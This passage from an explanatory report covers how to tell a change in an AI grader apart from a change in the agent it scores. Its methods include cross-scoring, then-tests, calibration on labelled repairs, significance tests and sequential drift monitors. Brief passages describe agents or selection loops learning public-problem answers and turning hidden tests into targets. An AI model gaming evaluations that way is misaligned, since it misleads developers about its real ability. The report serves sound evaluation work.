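The new version wrote more damaging critiques, but it didn't rate papers lower than the old version did when given the same critique. After the critiques were rewritten to keep only the technical points, the new version's listed a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for the old version's. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked the weaknesses in 30 papers' critiques and found that the papers' text supported over 80% of them for both versions. A developer who looked only at acceptance rates could easily have concluded that the new version was applying a stricter standard, when it was actually reading more thoroughly.

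The result for the rater depended on its inputs. On 22 of the papers, the new version was 17 points more lenient than the old when it rated critiques alone, but 14 points harsher when it could also read the paper. Developers should therefore give both graders the same inputs they have in ordinary use.

### Changes that an average hides

Comparing how two graders score the same work can also show what kind of change occurred. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, and the change between versions was different for each model.

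Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, both on a small set of anchors and on a wider pool of proposals. Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on average, but it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each one.

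When the whole scale has moved, developers can correct the new scores on average. Even for Qwen, though, this correction removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. If the grader now ranks work in a different order, developers have to rescore the old work, because no correction to the old scores can recover the new order. A grader that gives nearly everything the same score is no use for that task.

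Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 gradings to identify the kind of change before anyone relies on the new grader. They set the audit's thresholds after seeing some of the data, then applied it to two more pairs of models. In the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed about whether to accept a proposal in 12.5% of the audit examples and 33% of the wider pool. The audit detected the change but greatly understated its effect.

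A new grader can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In Sunkavalli's study, which scored essays from 0 to 1,000, two of the five updates raised the average score, by 45 and 125 points, and three lowered it, by 19, 71 and 133. Each grader's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, even though the most lenient grader's average was 219 points higher than the most severe grader's. A developer who tracks only the correlation can miss a large change in severity, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the correlation.

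### The then-test in quality-of-life research

Researchers who ask patients about their health before and after treatment have a similar difficulty, because illness can change what a patient means by "good health". Sprangers and Schwartz gave the usual definition of this "response shift" in 1999. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* that it covers a change in a person's internal standards, in the importance they give to different parts of health, or in what they understand health to mean.

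*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (2021) describes a 1979 study by Howard and others of a programme to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they described the programme as helpful. Howard and his colleagues suspected that the participants had changed what they counted as dogmatic. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their present state and then immediately re-rate their earlier state by the same present standards.

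Suppose a patient rates her health at 60 before treatment and 80 after it. In the then-test, she rates her earlier health at 72. Researchers would estimate that her health improved by 8 points and that her standards shifted by 12. Her three ratings correspond to three of the four scores in the bug-fixing example. The fourth would be a rating of her present health by her old standards, which she can't give because she no longer holds them. The then-test therefore can't measure the interaction, but developers can if the old grader still runs.

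Of the 82 then-test studies in Sawatzky and colleagues' review, 87% found at least one shift, and the median effect size was 0.22 standard deviations. But the then-test requires a patient to remember how she felt, so a difference between her first rating and the then-test may come from a faulty memory.

Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy. Patients' later accounts of the earlier period referred to the same stretch of time and described it in the same way in only 60 of 162 comparisons. The then-test also assumes that patients use the same standards for both ratings they give after treatment. But the patients' standards of comparison changed 83 times between those two ratings, more than the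 70 times they changed between the ratings before and after treatment.

*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (2010) tried to adjust the then-test for faulty memory in older hospital patients. But according to *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2026), a study of knee surgery, no valid method yet separates a change in standards from a memory error.

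Storing an agent's repairs solves the memory problem, because the new grader can judge exactly what the old one judged. But the grader might judge a repair differently if it can tell that an older version of the agent wrote it, so the developers should remove version names and dates and mix the old and new repairs together.

### Testing against ancestral opponents

Biologists and computer scientists who simulate evolution sometimes let two populations, such as pursuers and evaders, adapt to each other. A pursuer's score then depends on the evaders it meets. If both populations improve equally, the scores stay flat, and if the evaders get worse, the pursuers' scores rise even though the pursuers haven't improved.

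In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Cliff and Miller proposed testing current individuals against opponents from earlier generations. If the best pursuer of generation 30 catches the evaders of generations 10, 20 and 30 more often than the best pursuer of generation 20 does, the pursuers have probably improved. Similarly, developers whose grader evolves along with the agent can submit the latest repairs to every earlier grader.

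Testing against earlier opponents can also reveal cycles. Suppose evaders dodge left in generation 1, right in generation 2 and left again in generation 3, while pursuers always learn to catch the current kind. The generation 3 pursuer then fails against the generation 2 evader, but a test against current opponents alone would miss this.

The method covers only opponents that evolved, so a pursuer that beats all of them may still fail against a new kind of evader. A loss to an ancestor is also ambiguous. The new bug-fixing agent might fail an old grader because it has lost a skill, or because it no longer follows a formatting rule that the developers were right to drop. The number of tests grows quickly. With 100 generations, testing each pursuer against the evaders of its own and every earlier generation takes 5,050 contests.

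### Calibrating the grader on known answers

Cross-scoring can show that two graders differ, but not which one is right. To find that out, the developers need repairs whose quality they already know. Suppose people have carefully checked 100 repairs and found 50 good and 50 bad. The old grader accepts 45 of the good repairs and 5 of the bad, while the new grader accepts 48 of the good and 16 of the bad. The new grader is slightly better at recognising good repairs but much worse at rejecting bad ones.

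The developers can use these rates to correct the scores. If $s$ is the share of good repairs that a grader accepts, $f$ the share of bad ones it accepts, and $q$ its overall acceptance rate, the estimated share of good repairs is

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For the old agent, the old grader gives $(0.60-0.10)/(0.90-0.10) = 0.625$ and the new one gives $(0.72-0.32)/(0.96-0.32) = 0.625$, so the estimate is about 62 or 63 good repairs with either grader. For the new agent, the estimate is about 66 with the old grader and 75 with the new one. With so few labelled examples, this disagreement could be due to chance. If it persists with more labelled examples, at least one grader makes different errors on the new agent's repairs than on the labelled ones, and people need to label some of the new agent's repairs too.

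To calibrate each new grader, Ganesan's research system automatically runs it on at least four cases with known results before a search can begin. Another agent then tries to construct invalid answers that the grader accepts. In each of three runs, the final grader rejected between 18 and 24 of these answers. Yet one of these graders was the sorting grader that gave worse networks higher scores. The calibration set should therefore include pairs of valid answers in which one is known to be better.

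The examples with known answers also have to be new to the grader. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 already-decided papers it said it recognised, although three had been rejected and one withdrawn. Its decisions on similar papers suggested it would accept about five. The examples should also resemble current work. The acceptance rates of Opus 4.6 and 5.5 differed by only 14 points on older papers that neither said it recognised, compared with 44 and 68 points on two samples of new submissions.

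Calibration corrects averages better than individual verdicts. With a pass mark of 600, one of Sunkavalli's graders wrongly failed 56% of all essays. An adjustment based on 100 essays with human scores cut this to 10%, but the grader then wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of its results were still wrong.

### Comparing public and hidden scores

The developers can also compare scores on public problems with scores on hidden ones. If the public score rises from 60 to 80 and the hidden score only from 60 to 64, the agent has probably learned something specific to the public problems, such as their answers. But if a looser grader judges both sets, both scores rise together and the gap stays small. This comparison therefore detects leaks and overfitting but can miss a change in the grader, so it can't replace cross-scoring.

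The hidden problems also have to differ from the public ones. For some mathematical tasks, Ganesan's private score came from running the same checking program on the same answer a second time. This could expose a false report but not a fault in the program. In the search for planets, the hidden data were later observations of the same stars, and a claimed planet passed only if its star dimmed again when predicted. Developers of the bug-fixing agent could use bugs that users reported after the agent was finished, but they would have to allow for any difference in difficulty.

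### How many tasks a small change requires

By the old grader, the agent's score rose from 60 to 63. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be luck when both versions attempt the same tasks. It ignores the tasks on which they get the same result, because these don't show which version is better. If $b$ is the number of tasks that only the old version passes and $c$ the number that only the new one passes, the test statistic is

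$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the new version repairs 10 bugs that the old one missed and fails on 7 that the old one repaired, the statistic is $(10-7)^2/(10+7) = 9/17$, or about 0.5. In 17 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 7 happens 63% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence of improvement.

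To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$, the developers need about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

tasks, where $\psi$ is the share of tasks on which the versions get different results. With $\psi = 0.17$ and $d = 0.03$, this comes to about 1,480 tasks. If the versions differed on only 5 tasks in 100, with 4 gained and 1 lost, about 430 would be enough. If the developers tested each version on a separate set of bugs, they would need about 4,100 bugs for each.

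The change in the grader is much easier to establish. If, among the old agent's 100 repairs, the new grader accepted 14 that the old grader rejected and rejected 2 that the old grader accepted, the statistic would be $144/16 = 9$, well above 3.84. These 100 bugs would be enough to show that the grader has become more lenient, but far too few to show that the agent has improved.

If the grader is a fixed test suite, the developers can see directly whether its two versions judge these 100 repairs differently, and they need statistics only to judge whether the versions would differ on other repairs too. A language model may also give different verdicts on the same repair, so they should run each version of the grader twice and see how often its verdicts change. Zhang and Yang did this when they used each grader to pick the best 30% of proposals. Changing the version altered the selection by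 12 to 35 percentage points more than running the same version again.

When the grader gives marks instead of a pass or fail, a paired t-test can detect a change in the grader by comparing the two marks for each piece of work. In Sunkavalli's study, re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five updates at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Developers therefore have to decide the smallest change that matters to them before they choose how many pieces to re-mark.

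### False alarms from repeated checks

A grader can change at any time, so it makes sense to check it regularly. But false alarms build up over repeated checks, just as they do over tests for many separate bugs. After 20 independent checks at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. After a year of weekly checks, it is 93%.

Repeated checks can produce many false alarms even when they share data and so aren't independent. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common practice in which a team repeats a test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. On unchanged data streams, this gave a false alarm 75% of the time for ratings of an assistant's answers and 67% of the time for ratings of summaries.

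Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the grader is unchanged. Suppose the grader has always accepted 10% of known bad repairs. The developers start with a stake of 1 and regularly give the grader a known bad repair chosen at random. They multiply the stake by 2 if the grader accepts the repair and by 8/9 if the grader rejects it. While the grader is unchanged, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 8/9 = 1$, so the stake does not tend to grow.

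By Ville's inequality, if the grader hasn't changed, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the checks continue. The developers can therefore look at the stake after every check and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If the grader starts to accept 20% of bad repairs, the alarm takes roughly 70 checks on average. The calculation is essentially the same as in the sequential test for an agent's pass rate, except that it never ends with the conclusion that nothing has changed. Li's version adjusts the size of the bets as results arrive and tests for changes in both directions.

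The known examples also help the developers tell whether the agent or the grader caused a drop in scores. The examples and their human labels stay the same, so a change in the agent can't affect how the grader scores them. Li therefore runs one monitor on the agent's new work and another on the known examples. If the second monitor raises an alarm before the first or soon after it, the procedure attributes the drop to the grader.

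In one test, Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 known examples and one check for every five pieces of new work, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 pieces of work. With 50 examples and one check for every 20 pieces, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each kind of work.

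Checking too rarely can also lead developers to blame the agent for a change in its grader, and they might then withdraw a good version. When Li simulated a stricter grader with the sparser checks, the procedure wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the agent in 48 of 60 runs on assistants' answers, because the scores fell long before the known examples showed that the grader had changed. It never made this mistake with the more frequent checks.

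Once the developers have confirmed that the grader changed, they should rescore the old work or stop using the old scores. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, erases a grader's verdicts when that grader is replaced.

### What these checks can miss

Two graders can make the same mistake. If neither detects insecure code, an agent that writes more of it can score higher with both, and developers who rely on cross-scoring will attribute the rise to the agent. Adding graders may not help, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that pooling repeated verdicts adds little when the errors are correlated. A labelled set can expose a shared error only if it includes insecure repairs and the labellers recognised the fault. The developers therefore need different kinds of graders, such as a security scanner, a person and a language model, and should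 look closely at the repairs on which the graders disagree.

The comparison will have gaps if a model has been withdrawn. If the old grader is gone, the developers can't get the score of 63 in the example. They can still have the new grader judge the old repairs, which gives the same three scores as a then-test. If the old agent is gone, its stored repairs can still be graded, but it can't attempt new bugs or retry old ones with a longer time limit. The developers would then have to link the old and new tests through problems that appear in both. It is much easier to run the old and new models side by side before the provider withdraws the old one, and most of the work is in planning for it.

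Hidden tests can leak even if nobody sees the questions. A loop that keeps whichever candidate scores best on them selects partly for luck. Over many rounds, it also learns which kinds of change raise the hidden score, so that score gradually becomes another target. Comparing the hidden and public scores will then make the agent look better than it is. If the developers hold further problems back from selection, they should use them rarely and replace them after a few uses.

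The true objective can also change while every file, grader and label stays the same. Users who once wanted quick repairs may now care more about security. Li acknowledges that if the real standard has changed, a gap between the grader and the old labels is harder to interpret until somebody updates the labels. If the grader still agrees with the old labels, none of the automatic checks will detect the change.

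The developers can look for such a change by having people label some of the old repairs again without seeing the earlier labels. This is a then-test that doesn't rely on memory, because the old repairs are still available. People are inconsistent, so the developers should also have some of them label the same repairs twice within a short time, to see how much their labels vary even when their standard hasn't changed. If people now reject many more of the old repairs than that variation can explain, their standard has probably changed. Somebody then has to ask them why, because they may want something different from the software, or they may have noticed faults that were there all along.
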